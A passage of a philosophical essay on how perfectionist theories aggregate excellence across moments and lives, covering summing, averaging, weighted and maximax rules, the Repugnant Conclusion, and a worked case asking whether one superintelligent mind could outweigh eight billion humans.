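# Summing, averaging, maximax or mere existence: how perfectionists add up excellence, and whether one superintelligent mind could outweigh humanity

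## What does a perfectionist need to add up, and why does the rule matter?

In philosophy, perfectionism is the view that certain excellences are good in themselves, whether or not anyone desires or enjoys them. The usual examples are knowledge, great art, difficult achievements and deep relationships. In *Perfectionism*, Thomas Hurka (2021) lists Plato, Aristotle, Aquinas, Leibniz, Marx and Nietzsche as perfectionists.

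Perfectionism's main rivals are hedonism, on which only pleasure is good in itself, and the desire theory, on which a person's good is getting whatever that person wants. Hurka (2014), in *Value Theory*, compares them using Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that stimulates the brain to give the user the illusion of any activity, with all its pleasure. A hedonist has to call a life on the machine ideal. A desire theorist can object on behalf of people who don't want to plug in, but has to approve for people who do. A perfectionist objects in both cases, because the user has mostly false beliefs about their situation and never accomplishes anything, and so lacks knowledge and achievement. Hurka also discusses Freud, who refused painkillers near death so that he could think clearly. If the thinking gave him less pleasure than relief would have, a hedonist has to say he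 chose wrongly. A desire theorist approves because Freud wanted to think clearly, while a perfectionist thinks he was right to want it.

Perfectionists disagree about why these things are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) separates human-nature perfectionism, on which a good life develops whatever is central to being human, from objective-goods perfectionism, which lists the goods without appealing to human nature. (Hurka calls these the narrow and broad senses of the word.) Knowledge, for example, is good on the first version because it develops our rationality, while on the second it is simply good. A human-nature perfectionist needs an account of human nature that picks out the right properties, and many distinctively human properties, such as making fire, are trivial. An objective-goods perfectionist avoids that problem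 but still has to explain why one thing is on the list and another isn't.

Non-humanistic perfectionism values excellence wherever it occurs. Someone who thinks a great scientific discovery has value beyond what it does for human lives already holds a view of this kind.

The choice of version matters a great deal when one of the minds isn't human. A theory that equates the human good with the development of human nature has no implications for a machine, but it can be extended to one by picking an essence that humans share with other things. Hurka (2022), in *Nietzsche como um filósofo perfeccionista*, a Portuguese translation of a 2007 essay, finds that structure in Nietzsche, for whom the will to power is the essence of everything, stronger in a human than in a mollusc and stronger in a mollusc than in a stone. An objective-goods perfectionist can include machines more directly. If understanding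 a deep theorem is good because of what understanding is, it is hard to see why the species of the one who understands should matter. The list of goods could still be restricted to human lives, but that would need its own defence.

### Across moments and across lives

A perfectionist who cared only about their own excellence would have one thing to add up, the stretches of a single life. Egoistic versions of that kind exist. Others give each person just as basic a reason to promote everyone else's excellence, and at all times. Hurka's book *Perfectionism* (1993) takes this form, and a critical notice of it by Ishtiyaque Haji (1996), in *Consequentialist Perfectionism*, quotes his description of the structure. People achieve some degree of perfection at particular times. One function turns those degrees into the "lifetime value" of a complete life. A second function turns the lifetime values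 into "global value", the quantity that the theory directs everyone to promote. In symbols, with e₁, e₂ and so on for the excellence in the successive moments of one life:

p = f(e₁, e₂, …) for each life, and V = g(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) for the world.

A full theory has to supply both f and g, and neither is obvious.

The choice of f affects how we judge a composer who works for five decades, at level 8 in the first three and level 2 in the last two. If f is a sum, the late work raises the career's value from 24 to 28. If f is an average, the late work lowers it from 8 to 5.6. If f is the highest point reached, the late work makes no difference. Hurka thinks averaging has real appeal in judging excellence, though nobody would propose it for pleasure. Many people believe that an athlete or an artist has a better career by stopping not long after the peak, but no one believes that extra happy years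 make a life worse merely because they are less happy than the earlier ones.

Christopher Frugé, in *Aggregating Personal Value*, collects further candidates from the literature on well-being, among them Michael Slote's proposal that goods in the prime of life weigh more than goods outside it, and the view that any decline in a life counts against it over and above the lower level it leads to. David Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, argues that the value of a period depends on the order and structure of its events, so a life that improves and a life that declines can differ in value even if their moments have the same sum. Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, likewise argues that adding causes trouble within a single life as well as between persons. All three write about how well a life goes for the person living it, which isn't quite the same as how much excellence it contains.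 Still, given what people say about careers, a perfectionist has at least as much reason to worry about the shape of a life.

The order of the two steps, combining across moments and combining across persons, can also affect the result. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, shows this for happiness, and the same arithmetic applies to excellence. If a theory sums at both steps, the order makes no difference, because the same quantities go into the same total, but if it averages at either step, the order matters. Hurka imagines a very happy world in which almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year and one person enjoys only 900. If we average across the people alive at each moment and then sum the moments, that person's remaining years lower every average they enter, so the world does better if their life is cut short. If we instead sum within each life and then average across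 lives, cutting that life short shrinks its total, so the world does worse. A theory can average across persons only, across moments only, or across both, and can take the steps in either order, so six different theories could be called "average".

Hurka also asks what could justify using one rule across moments and another across persons, since the two problems have the same form. He finds no good answer for happiness. The question is awkward for perfectionists too, and anyone who sums within lives and averages between them should have an answer.

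### One number per life

From here on, we assume that the excellence within each life has already been combined into a single number, p, the life's level of perfection. In doing so we take a position on the question of order, since we combine moments into lives before combining lives into a world.

The number has some basis in *Value Theory*, where Hurka describes what raises the value of particular goods. Knowledge is worth more the further its content reaches across space, time and objects, and the more other knowledge it explains, so knowing a physical law is worth more than knowing a fact about one falling stone. Achievement is worth more when the goal stretches over many years or people and requires many subordinate goals. These criteria allow rough comparisons, but they can't show that one life stands at exactly 9 and another at exactly 3, and they leave open whether all excellences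 fit on a single scale. The exact figures are an idealisation that makes the rules easy to compare.

For example, one world might have three lives, at levels 9, 3 and 3, a second might have two lives, each at level 6, and a third might have five lives, each at level 4. An aggregation rule, the g in the formula above, uses the levels in each world to rank the worlds.

| Rule | What it does | 9, 3, 3 | 6, 6 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 |
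|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | Adds the levels of all lives | 15 | 12 | 20 |
| Average view | Divides that sum by the number of lives | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Geometrism, with r = 1.5 | Ranks lives from best to worst, divides them by 1, r, r² and so on, then adds | 12.3 | 10 | 10.4 |
| Maximax | Counts only the best life, or the few best | 9 | 6 | 4 |
| Existence view, if a supreme good takes level 9 | Asks above all whether each supreme good exists | yes | no | no |

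On the total view, the world of five modest lives is the best of the three. On the average view it is the worst, and the world with two lives at level 6 is best. On maximax, the first world is best, and its two lesser lives make no difference. People who hold these different views can agree on all the facts, and on how excellent each life is, and still rank the worlds differently.

Theodore Sider (1991) introduced geometrism in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*. It belongs to a family of rules on which each further life at a given level adds less value the more lives there are. Hurka (1983) had defended similar rules in *Value and population size*. The theorist chooses how much less the later lives count, and that choice can reverse the ranking. When r is 1.5, as in the table, the 9, 3, 3 world ranks first, but when r is 1.1, the discount is small enough that the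 world with five lives at level 4 ranks first again, by 16.7 to 14.2.

Some rules rank worlds without giving them a score. Leximax compares the best lives first and looks at the next best only to break a tie, so the world 9, 3, 3 would lose to a world of 9, 4, 1 and beat any world whose best life is at 8. Lexical priority applies the same idea to goods, so any amount of the higher good outranks every amount of the lower. *Perfectionism and the Repugnant Conclusion* examines a proposal of this sort by Derek Parfit, who used the name "Perfectionism" for the narrower claim that the best things in life have this kind of priority.

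The existence view, and the related view Hurka calls single-peak perfection, need information that the levels leave out. On the existence view, what matters most is that each supreme good is realised at all, not how often or by how many. On the single-peak view, the first achievement of a good counts for more than any later one. To apply either view, we have to know what the life at level 9 contains. If it contains the fortieth proof of some great theorem rather than the first, a world can have a very high p in it and gain little.

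A perfectionist could also weight the levels before adding them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of perfectionism on which a life with twice as much perfection has more than twice the value. Squaring each level is one crude way to do this, and it gives 99 for the first world, 72 for the second and 80 for the third. So a perfectionist can favor the highest levels of perfection without ignoring the lesser lives.

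For utilitarians, these disputes arise almost only when the number of people varies. *Population Ethics*, an introductory chapter, explains that they agree about what to promote when the population is fixed, because dividing two sums by the same number can't change which is larger. Perfectionists can disagree even then. Three lives at 9, 3 and 3 have a lower sum and a lower average than three lives at 6 each, but a higher peak. So a perfectionist who couldn't affect who exists would still have to decide whether to spread effort or concentrate it.

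### From better worlds to right actions

All these rules rank worlds, but none of them alone implies that anyone should do anything. Sider pairs each ranking with a separate principle of action, roughly that it is right to do what one does in the best of the worlds one can bring about. This principle identifies the right act only when combined with a ranking.

Perfectionists have some reason to like that principle, since it seems we should seek as much excellence as possible. Hurka observes that the Olympic motto isn't about moderate speed. But perfectionists don't have to accept the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions some who would let people favour their own projects to some degree, and others who would forbid certain ways of treating a person even for the sake of more perfection overall. John Rawls noted that perfectionism is often only one part of a larger moral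 theory. A person can therefore accept that one world is better than another and still think it wrong to bring about the better one by killing someone. This distinction hardly matters when comparing small imaginary worlds, but it matters a good deal when one of the worlds has no humans in it.

### Eight billion humans and one mind

We can now apply the rules to a harder case, in which there are eight billion humans. One of them, a Goethe or a Newton, has a life at level 100, and every other human life is at level 10. The human levels sum to 80,000,000,090, their average is just above 10, and the highest is 100. There is also, or could be, one superintelligent mind whose intellectual powers far exceed those of any human. We leave its level, M, open because much depends on it and nobody knows how to measure it.

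The case assumes a form of perfectionism that values excellence in any kind of mind. It also assumes that M and the human levels lie on one scale, which is open to doubt, and that the mind counts as one life, however large or long-lasting it is. The case leaves out people who have already died, but Sider's formulas cover everyone who ever exists in a world. A theorist who follows him would have to add about a hundred billion earlier humans to both sides of any choice we could actually face.

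"Could the mind outweigh humanity?" can mean at least three things. In *replacement*, we compare a world containing only the mind with a world containing only the eight billion humans. The two worlds have no one in common, and they differ in both the number of lives and how good those lives are.

In *removal*, the mind exists either way, so we compare the mind alone with the mind and the humans together. The only question is what eight billion human lives add to a world that already contains the mind. An answer about replacement doesn't settle this, because someone could think the mind alone is better than the humans alone and still think it would be a loss if the humans went.

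In *transfer*, all the humans survive, but energy, materials or labour that would have gone to them go to the mind instead. The humans' levels fall, and M rises by whatever the mind can achieve with those resources.

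## Should the excellence of all lives simply be summed?

On the total view, the value of a world with n lives is the sum of their levels of perfection:

V = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ.

Summing is appealing largely because the formula is so simple. It gives nobody special weight, so a gain of five units adds five to the world's total whether it goes to a Newton or to a child learning fractions. What a life adds also doesn't depend on who else exists. A good potter in ancient Egypt, at level 12, added 12 to the total however many other potters there were. And someone who sums both across moments and across persons can easily answer Hurka's question about why the two steps should differ, since on their view the steps don't differ.

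Many people find it natural to think that anyone's existence is in itself good, and makes the world in one way better, if that person's life is worth living. Parfit (2016) calls this the "Simple View". The perfectionist counterpart is that any life with some excellence in it makes the world a little better. This is hard to deny about one modest life, since denying it means saying that a competent carpenter's life made the world no better, but it leads to problems when there are a great many modest lives.

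### A trillion and one modest lives

*Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit, 1986) compares ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life with a far larger population whose lives are barely worth living. People in the larger population never suffer, but all they have is "muzak and potatoes" (muzak is bland background music). If we go by the total quantity of whatever makes life worth living, the larger population is better once it is large enough. Parfit calls this result the Repugnant Conclusion. He compares the larger population to a vast heap of bottles that holds more milk than any other collection, although each bottle contains only one drop.

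In the perfectionist version, the ten billion people are all at level 100, so their levels sum to a trillion. In another world every life is at level 1, which means each person learns only a few isolated facts and finishes only a few small jobs. That world has the greater sum if it contains at least a trillion and one people. At level 0.01, it would take slightly more than a hundred trillion. In general, if n lives are at a high level h, their sum is exceeded by more than nh/l lives at any low level l above zero. The eight billion humans in our worked case are easier to outweigh, because most of them are only at level 10. It takes 80,000,000,091 lives at level 1 to exceed their sum.

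A defender of the total view can answer that other principles imply the same conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, accepts the conclusion and derives it without assuming that we should sum. He starts with one million people at level 100, then raises each of them to 101 and adds 99 million new people at level 1. He thinks this must be an improvement, because the original people all gain and the new people have lives worth living. Next, he puts all 100 million people at level 3. This raises the total from 200 million to 300 million and the average from 2 to 3, and it removes the inequality, so he counts it as an improvement too. If "better than" is transitive, 100 million people at level 3 are better than one million at level 100.

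Huemer's numbers measure well-being, and his argument is weaker if they measure excellence instead. He supports adding the 99 million by pointing out that everyone who would exist in either world would prefer the larger one out of self-interest. Those preferences are some evidence about well-being, but perfectionists have less reason to go by them, because they don't think excellence is good because people want it. The levelling is even more doubtful. Huemer is probably right that almost no one thinks equality makes a world worse, but a perfectionist can object to the levelling without thinking so, because it takes a million people from 101 down to 3, and afterwards nobody does whatever those people were doing at 101. Parfit also ends up resisting changes like this, on the grounds that the best things in life would be lost.

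### Why Hurka rejects summing

In his 1993 book, Hurka rejects additive principles. He holds that their repugnant conclusions are even more repellent for perfectionist values than for others. For example, he thinks no number of successfully tied shoelaces could make up for the loss of Achilles' greatest feats.

Letting enough small goods outweigh any great one seems worse for excellence than for pleasure. A trillion mild pleasures are at least a trillion occasions on which somebody feels good, and a hedonist can find something to want in that. It's harder to see why anyone who admires achievement would want a trillion tied shoelaces. Hurka's own criteria for the value of knowledge support this doubt, since a trillion people who each know one fact about one falling stone don't between them know the law of gravity. The total theorist will reply that the levels already reflect this, because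 whoever discovers the law gets a much higher number. That's true, but enough small numbers will still add up to more than any finite number.

The Achilles example has a gap, though, because it compares things that one man might do. Parfit's similar case also concerns a single life. He could have a hundred years of extremely high quality, the "Century of Ecstasy", or live forever on muzak and potatoes, the "Drab Eternity". He would choose the century, even though the sum of small goods in the eternity grows without limit. In both examples, the person who loses the great things is the person who gets the small ones. In the world of a trillion modest lives, the small achievements belong to other people, who would otherwise not have existed, and we might think their having something matters in a way that Achilles' extra shoelaces don't. So the examples count against summing across lives only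 if we should judge the excellence of a world roughly as we judge the excellence of a life. That is a further premise, though many perfectionists will find it plausible.

Huemer tries to explain the intuition away. He suspects that when we compare the two populations, we ask which we would rather belong to, and so ignore how many other people get to live. This could explain much of the reaction when the subject is happiness, but it explains less about excellence, since I can be very glad not to be Achilles and still think the world would be worse without his feats.

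In 1983, Hurka already thought that rules with diminishing value had more attractive consequences, across a wide range of cases, than either the total or the average principle. The rule he defends in his 1993 book also lies between these two principles.

### Irritated geniuses

In *Repugnance and Perfection*, Venkatesh (2020) argues that perfectionists have much less reason to reject the Repugnant Conclusion than they suppose. He distinguishes two claims that people tend to conflate. The weaker claim is that for any population of at least ten billion very good lives, *some* possible population of barely good lives would be better. The stronger claim is that a large enough population of *any* kind of barely good life would be better.

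The difference matters because a life can be barely worth living in several ways. It can be drab, as Parfit imagined, or it can contain everything that makes a very good life good, along with enough misery to cancel nearly all of the benefit. Venkatesh describes "Cinderella lives", in which the misery comes first, and "Job lives", in which it comes last. In his favourite case, a population has a chronic illness, but painkillers in the water supply completely suppress the pain. The dose then falls gradually as the population grows. People still make the same art, do the same science and have the same friendships, but constant background pain leaves their lives only just worth living.

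Each of these people has as much of the best things in life as before, and there are more people, so the world contains more of the best things. Venkatesh thinks the best things would probably be better too. If there were a thousand times as many artists as gifted as Shakespeare or Bach, they would build on one another's work and produce greater art. He concludes that anyone who ranks worlds purely by the best things in life has to accept the weaker claim. Perfectionism counts only against the stronger one, since a drab population has none of these goods, however large it is.

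One could object that the value of a life depends on its shape, so we can't assume that adding pain to a good life would bring it to just above zero. Venkatesh replies that even if the value of a life isn't the sum of its parts, his argument needs only that enough badness, placed wherever necessary, would bring a very good life down to that level. Denying this is much less plausible than saying that shape matters. One could also object that the Repugnant Conclusion compares populations with other things equal, and the amount of great art isn't equal here. He answers that this condition excludes only unrelated differences, such as everyone in the drab population being very beautiful, whereas a larger population that keeps the same activities has more art because it is larger.

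I think his argument succeeds against the conclusion about welfare that he targets, but it doesn't answer Hurka's objection. A composer in constant pain has low welfare but may still be at p = 100. Freud, who thought clearly without his painkillers, was perhaps close to this. Twenty billion such lives have twice the total excellence of ten billion comfortable lives at level 100, with the same average and the same peak. Preferring the twenty billion therefore doesn't sacrifice quality for quantity, at least as far as excellence goes. Hurka finds a trillion lives at p = 1 repellent, and none of those could be the life of a Bach in constant pain, because p already includes a Bach's excellence and would be much higher.

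If p is a sum over the moments of a life, a life could be at level 1 because it is extremely short, or because it contains one superb hour and nothing else. Parfit considers a large population in which each person once has one of the best experiences, and finds it less repugnant to call that population better. That seems right to me, but the total view gives a trillion lives without a superb hour the same value as a trillion lives with one, provided that each life still reaches level 1.

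Someone might still use Venkatesh's cases to defend the total view. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* (2020) appeals to the principle that the conclusion counts as evidence against total theories only if every instance of it appears repugnant. A world of irritated geniuses may well not appear repugnant. But this principle is too demanding, because a theory that ranks some worlds acceptably can still imply a terrible ranking of others.

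A sum of excellence also leaves out suffering. An enormous number of people in the irritated population are in pain, and the sum would be the same if they weren't. Parfit thinks we should reject the view, which he calls Nietzschean, that preventing great suffering always ranks below preserving or creating the best things. A perfectionist who agrees has to give suffering some weight of its own, whichever rule they use for excellence.

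### Giving great lives more weight

Perhaps the mistake is to let a unit of excellence count the same wherever it falls. We can write the weighted version of perfectionism from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy as

V = w(p₁) + w(p₂) + … + w(pₙ),

where w rises more and more steeply as p goes up. If we square the levels, a rise from 10 to 11 adds 21 to the value of the world, and a rise from 99 to 100 adds 199.

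This changes how we should use scarce resources. Suppose a teacher can raise either a beginner's level from 10 to 15 or a master's from 90 to 91. If we simply sum the levels, the beginner should get the lessons, because the total rises by 5 rather than 1. But if we square the levels first, teaching the master adds 181 and teaching the beginner only 125, so the master should get them. Some people will find that objectionable, but others want a theory with this result. The encyclopedia quotes Thomas Nagel, who thinks a society should foster the best even though not everyone can share in it. His examples include haute cuisine and exquisite houses.

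Squaring the levels also makes Huemer's levelling lower the total instead of raising it. The million people at level 100 contribute 10 billion. Raising them to 101 and adding the 99 million modest lives brings the total to 10.3 billion, but putting everyone at level 3 reduces it to 0.9 billion. A perfectionist who squares the levels can therefore accept Huemer's addition of people and reject the levelling as a disaster.

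But this only raises the number of people needed. Each life at level 3 now contributes 9, so 1,111,111,112 of them outweigh the original million. Ten billion lives at level 100 contribute a hundred trillion, so a hundred trillion and one lives at level 1 outweigh them. Cubing only raises the required number of level 1 lives another hundredfold. Whatever the weights, more than n × w(h)/w(l) lives at the low level will outweigh n lives at the high level, so long as the weights are finite and the low level has some positive weight.

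According to the encyclopedia, too, a finite multiplier can't avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, and only absolute priority for the greater goods would. Such priority has its own problems, though, since seeing a Picasso may be better than seeing a Braque but is hardly infinitely better. *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* points out that prioritarians about happiness, who give extra weight to benefits for the worse off rather than to the greater goods, also reach the Repugnant Conclusion by a weighted sum.

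We could instead give the lowest lives no positive weight. Venkatesh discusses John Broome's idea of a "neutral level", below which a life may be worth living for the person who has it without making the world better. For excellence, we might set this level at 20 and count how far each life is above or below it. Ten billion lives at level 100 then contribute 800 billion, and slightly more than 800 billion lives at level 21 outweigh them. This is easier to accept, because those lives have about twice the excellence of an ordinary human life in our worked case. The drawback is that an ordinary human life, at level 10, now counts as minus 10, so the eight billion humans make the world worse than an empty one.

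### Two monsters

The unwelcome sums so far have come from large numbers of people, but a single being could also produce one. Nozick imagined a utility monster that gains more happiness from any resource than everyone else loses by giving it up. He argued that if we ought to maximise the sum of happiness, we ought to let the monster have everything, including what we need to live. The perfectionist's version of the monster gains excellence instead of happiness. A superintelligent mind would be such a monster if it always achieved more excellence with the next unit of energy than humans lost by giving it up.

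Parfit replies that for Nozick's claim to be true, the monster's life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as anyone else's. He says we can't imagine such a life even dimly, and he doesn't think we can test a moral principle on a case we can't imagine. In our worked case, the mind would need slightly more excellence than 800 million Newtons.

His other reply is that the enormous drab population is itself a utility monster, whose greater sum comes from the number of lives instead of the quality of one. He says we can imagine this monster, because we know roughly what a life of muzak and potatoes would be like and only have to add that there would be very many such lives. Parfit therefore thinks the real objection to the total view is the Repugnant Conclusion, not Nozick's monster.

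It doesn't matter to him that nobody could produce the drab population. He considers the view that only the relief or prevention of suffering matters, which implies that it would be best if all life on Earth were painlessly destroyed. Saying that we lack the means would not defend that view.

Parfit's contrast between the two monsters is less sharp than he makes it. Huemer, following Broome, points out that we imagine all numbers beyond a certain size in much the same way. In his joke, a man is alarmed to hear that the sun will burn out in five billion years, then relieved when the lecturer repeats the figure, because he thought he had heard five million. If we are like this man, "very many" is not a small thing to add to the picture. Still, Hurka is bothered mostly by what each of the trillion modest lives lacks, and we can picture that well enough.

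The reply about imagination is also weaker against a perfectionist monster than against Nozick's. To imagine someone millions of times happier than us, we would have to imagine how that feels. Excellence depends much less on how a life feels, so we can describe a great deal of it from the outside. We can conceive of a mind that settled every open question in mathematics in one morning, strange as it would be. But we can't tell whether that work would be worth a thousand times as much as Newton's or a billion times as much, and Parfit is still right about that.

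Giving higher levels extra weight makes it harder for a large, drab population to outweigh an excellent one, but much easier for a single mind to outweigh humanity. If levels are squared, it takes a hundred times as many lives at level 1 to outweigh ten billion at level 100. But the level at which a single mind outweighs our eight billion humans falls from about 80 billion to about 894,000.

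## Should excellence be averaged instead?

On the average view, the value of a world is the sum of its lives' levels divided by the number of lives:

V = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

Parfit observes that summing implies that only quantity matters, while averaging implies that only quality does. Averaging is therefore an obvious alternative for a perfectionist who can't accept that a trillion and one lives at level 1 are better than ten billion at level 100. By average, the larger world scores 1 and the smaller one 100, and adding more people at level 1 to the larger world will never close the gap. We often judge excellence in roughly this way, as when we don't usually consider one orchestra better than another because it has more players.

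The average view ranks worlds only by their general level of excellence, though, so a world with people at levels 9, 3 and 3 is worse than one with people at 6 and 6. On this view, one person alone at level 101 also makes a better world than ten billion people at level 100, so it would be better to lose nearly all great art in exchange for one slightly greater artist.

### Adam and Eve

Sider takes an example from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Adam and Eve are alone in the world, each at level 100. They can create a hundred people who would each be at 99, and they will stay at 100 themselves either way. Creating the people raises the sum from 200 to 10,100 but lowers the average from 100 to about 99.02, so the fuller world is worse on the average view. If people should bring about the best world they can, it would then be wrong to create the hundred. Sider finds this unbelievable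 and thinks quantity has some value, particularly when there are so few people.

His numbers measure how well the lives go for the people living them. If they measure excellence instead, we can no longer appeal to how glad the hundred would be to exist, but the objection hardly depends on that. In our worked case, 100 is the level of someone like Newton, so Adam and Eve are two people at that level who choose not to have a hundred others exist, each within one per cent of their own level. It's hard to see how anyone who cares about discovery could think the world better without those hundred people.

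The objection is weaker if the new people are ordinary. A hundred lives at level 10 would lower the average to about 11.8, and a perfectionist who thinks a composer spoils a career by working past the peak may feel that these lives spoil the world in a similar way. But the average view still faces the objection, because it also counts adding the hundred near-Newtons as a loss, though a smaller one.

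Another objection to averaging does get weaker when we switch from welfare to excellence. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* (Tarsney, Geruso and Spears, 2023) mentions the Sadistic Conclusion, on which it is sometimes better to add people with terrible lives than people with good ones. If ten people are at welfare level 10, adding one person at −1 leaves an average of 9, whereas adding a hundred people at 1 leaves an average of about 1.8. It isn't clear that a life can have negative excellence. If it can't, the worst implication of this kind is that adding one person who never learns or achieves anything can be better than adding a hundred who each achieve a little. That is odd, but it doesn't require anyone to have a terrible life.

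### The hermit and the Egyptians

An act of *mere addition*, in Sider's sense, creates exactly one person with a life worth living, affects nobody else, and has doing nothing as its only alternative. He reports an argument by James Hudson about an act of this kind. Suppose someone creates an utter hermit, who never interacts with anyone. In a perfectionist version, the hermit could spend a contented life proving theorems in a cave, at level 12. If the ancient Egyptians were numerous and lived superbly, the average over everyone who ever lives might be 15, and the hermit lowers it. If they were numerous and lived miserably, the average might be 9, and the hermit raises it. So creating the hermit is wrong in the first case and right in the second, though nothing about the hermit has changed. Sider calls this absurd. (Hudson also turned the hermit against rules that lie between summing and averaging.)

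Parfit makes a similar point with a larger group. He imagines a past century in which people live on both sides of the Atlantic, unaware of each other, and those in the Americas are worse off but still have lives well worth living. An averager has to say that it would have been better if the Americas had been empty, and Parfit asks why the people there are "such a blot on the Universe".

A perfectionist can say more in reply than a utilitarian can. Parfit relies partly on the fact that the extra people's existence is bad for no one. But someone who values excellence in itself, and not only for the person who has it, can think that something makes a whole worse without harming anyone, as a dull poem can make an anthology worse. This is probably the best defence of averaging excellence. I doubt that it applies to the hermit, because a dull poem makes an anthology worse mainly by taking up pages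 and attention that better poems could have had, and the hermit takes up nothing that others could have used.

Excellence is partly comparative, and that might also matter. If the Egyptians had already proved the hermit's theorems, perhaps the hermit achieves less by proving them again. But that is a reason to lower the hermit's own level, and it depends on what the Egyptians proved, whereas on the average view the hermit's contribution would depend just as much on how well the Egyptians made pots.

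Tarsney and colleagues accept that some lives bear on the value of adding another. An egalitarian could reasonably think it bad to create someone who would be much worse off than everyone else in their community. Perhaps a painter's teachers and rivals bear on the value of the painter's life in a similar way. The hermit has neither, so this doesn't help the average view with Hudson's case.

One could try to exclude the ancient Egyptians by averaging over smaller groups. Grill (2023), in *Sum of Averages*, proposes averaging the lifetime welfare of the people born in each period and then adding up the averages. The Egyptians' welfare then doesn't affect whether a birth today is good. Tarsney and colleagues reply that it would still affect whether a birth in ancient Mesoamerica was good, and that a parent there had no more reason to care about people across an ocean she couldn't cross than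 we have to care about people in the distant past. Today the same rule would make the value of a birth depend on any people in galaxies we can't reach.

They also show that a change can count as an improvement under the rule even if it makes everyone worse off. Suppose two people, at levels 31 and 21, are born in one period, and a third, at level 11, is born in the next. The averages are 26 and 11, which add up to 37. If everyone is instead one level lower and the middle person is born in the second period, the first average rises to 30 and the second to 15. The total rises to 45, although the same three people exist and each is worse off. The same problem arises if the numbers are levels of excellence. Neither plain summing nor plain averaging has this defect.

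### Averaging over the living or over everyone

Grill's rule divides people by when they are born. A cruder rule, *time-slice* averaging, counts only the people alive at a given moment. Parfit notes that some writers state the average principle this way, which implies that it would have been better if everyone except the best-off had suddenly died. His own version is *timeless* and covers everyone who ever lives, so people who die early remain in the average, with shorter lives than they would have had.

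The two rules give different results for early deaths, as they did for the person at 900 in Hurka's very happy world. Suppose two sculptors each have forty years of work ahead, one achieving 10 units of excellence a year and the other 5. If both live the full forty years, the world's value is 300 under either rule. If the lesser sculptor dies after twenty years, the time-slice average is 7.5 a year for the first twenty years and 10 a year for the next twenty, for a total of 350. The timeless value is the average of the sculptors' lifetime totals, 400 and 100, which is 250.

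Parfit's defence works only if further years add to the value of a life, and Hurka shows that it fails if we average within lives as well as across them. Someone who has enjoyed 1,000 units of happiness a year, and will enjoy only 900 a year from now on, lowers the average of their own life by living on, so this theory also implies that they should die. This result is more awkward for perfectionists than for utilitarians, because averaging within a life has some appeal for excellence but almost none for happiness. A perfectionist who averages at both steps has to say that it would have been better if our composer had died at the end of the third decade, before the weak late work, even when the average includes everyone who ever lived.

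Hurka's general reply to objections about killing, which *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) quotes from *Value and population size*, is that separate constraints have to forbid killing existing people. Those constraints rule out murder, but if the composer dies of a fever, the average view still implies that the fever made the world better.

Timeless averaging has its own drawback, because a high average in the past can count against creating new lives. In Hurka's example, human lives so far have averaged 100,000 units of happiness, on a scale where the best real lives today contain about 1,000. Then winter disappears, and without ice and snow each future life will contain only 90,000. Under the timeless rule, everyone should stop having children and let humanity die out. Applied to excellence, the rule would require the same of the people who come after any golden age, unless they could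 at least match its average.

Time-slice averaging avoids this because each further period adds its own positive average to the sum. But for the same reason, it implies that a history in which people never achieve more than a little, if it lasts long enough, is better than a splendid one.

### A one-in-a-billion chance of being alone

So far we have assumed we know how many people there are. Tarsney (2021) argues in *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* that averaging gives very bad results when we aren't certain of this. Solipsism is the hypothesis that only I exist and everyone else is a figment of my mind. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to give it a probability below one in a billion, because metaphysicians agree on so little.

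His example is Ava, who accepts the timeless average view about welfare and maximises expected value. She can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. If other people are real, she thinks there are 10¹⁸ beings with welfare, a cautious estimate of the number of mammals that have lived since the dinosaurs died out. Giving away the million units would then raise the average by 10⁻¹², while keeping one unit would raise it by only 10⁻¹⁸. But if she is the only being, keeping the unit raises the average by a whole unit. She gives this possibility a probability of one in a billion, so it adds 10⁻⁹ to the expected value of keeping the unit, a thousand times the expected value of giving. On this view, Ava should therefore be selfish, even though she is almost sure that generosity would do a million times more good.

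The perfectionist version is weaker because, if I am the only mind there is, I am in much the same position as someone on Nozick's experience machine and have less excellence to gain. But I could still prove theorems, and even if the gain shrank to a hundredth of a unit, it would be worth ten times as much in expectation as the generous option.

The other reason, which makes a bigger difference, is that a mouse may have no excellence at all, and it isn't obvious that it should count as a life at level zero. On the total view this doesn't matter, because adding a zero changes nothing, but on the average view each zero lowers the average. If we count only humans, of whom there have been about 10¹¹, Ava's generous option is worth 10⁻⁵ and easily wins. But she still has to give her own excellence about a hundred times as much weight as anyone else's. If she thinks the probability of solipsism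 is one in a hundred, which Tarsney doesn't regard as unreasonable, the selfish option wins again.

The argument also works without solipsism. Tarsney imagines someone who is 99 per cent sure that the universe will eventually contain at least 10⁵⁰ beings with welfare, but sees a 1 per cent chance that it will contain only 10²⁰. An improvement moves the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller universe, so this person should act almost entirely as if the unlikely hypothesis were true.

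*Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* replies by appealing to the self-indication assumption. On this assumption, my existence is evidence for hypotheses in proportion to how many observers they contain. In Ava's case, that would divide the odds of solipsism by 10¹⁸ and cancel its advantage. But the assumption is controversial, and it also favours the hypothesis that there are infinitely many people, in which case Ava's actions probably wouldn't affect the average.

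Tarsney considers changing the decision theory instead. Teruji Thomas has suggested dividing the expected total by the expected number of people. This removes the problem, but it can rank one option above another that is better however things turn out. If neither solution works, Tarsney thinks we must either reject the average view or accept that acting selfishly is the best way to improve the world.

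### When most lives are beyond our reach

Most lives, most clearly those of the dead, will be the same whatever we choose. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call these lives the background population. They prove that when it is large enough, many non-summing rules rank our options the same way some summing rule does. They write about welfare but say that their formal results don't depend on that.

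For averaging, we can see why with a little algebra. Suppose the background contains N lives with an average level of c, and we can add n new lives whose levels sum to T. The new average is

(Nc + T) / (N + n) = c + (T − nc) / (N + n).

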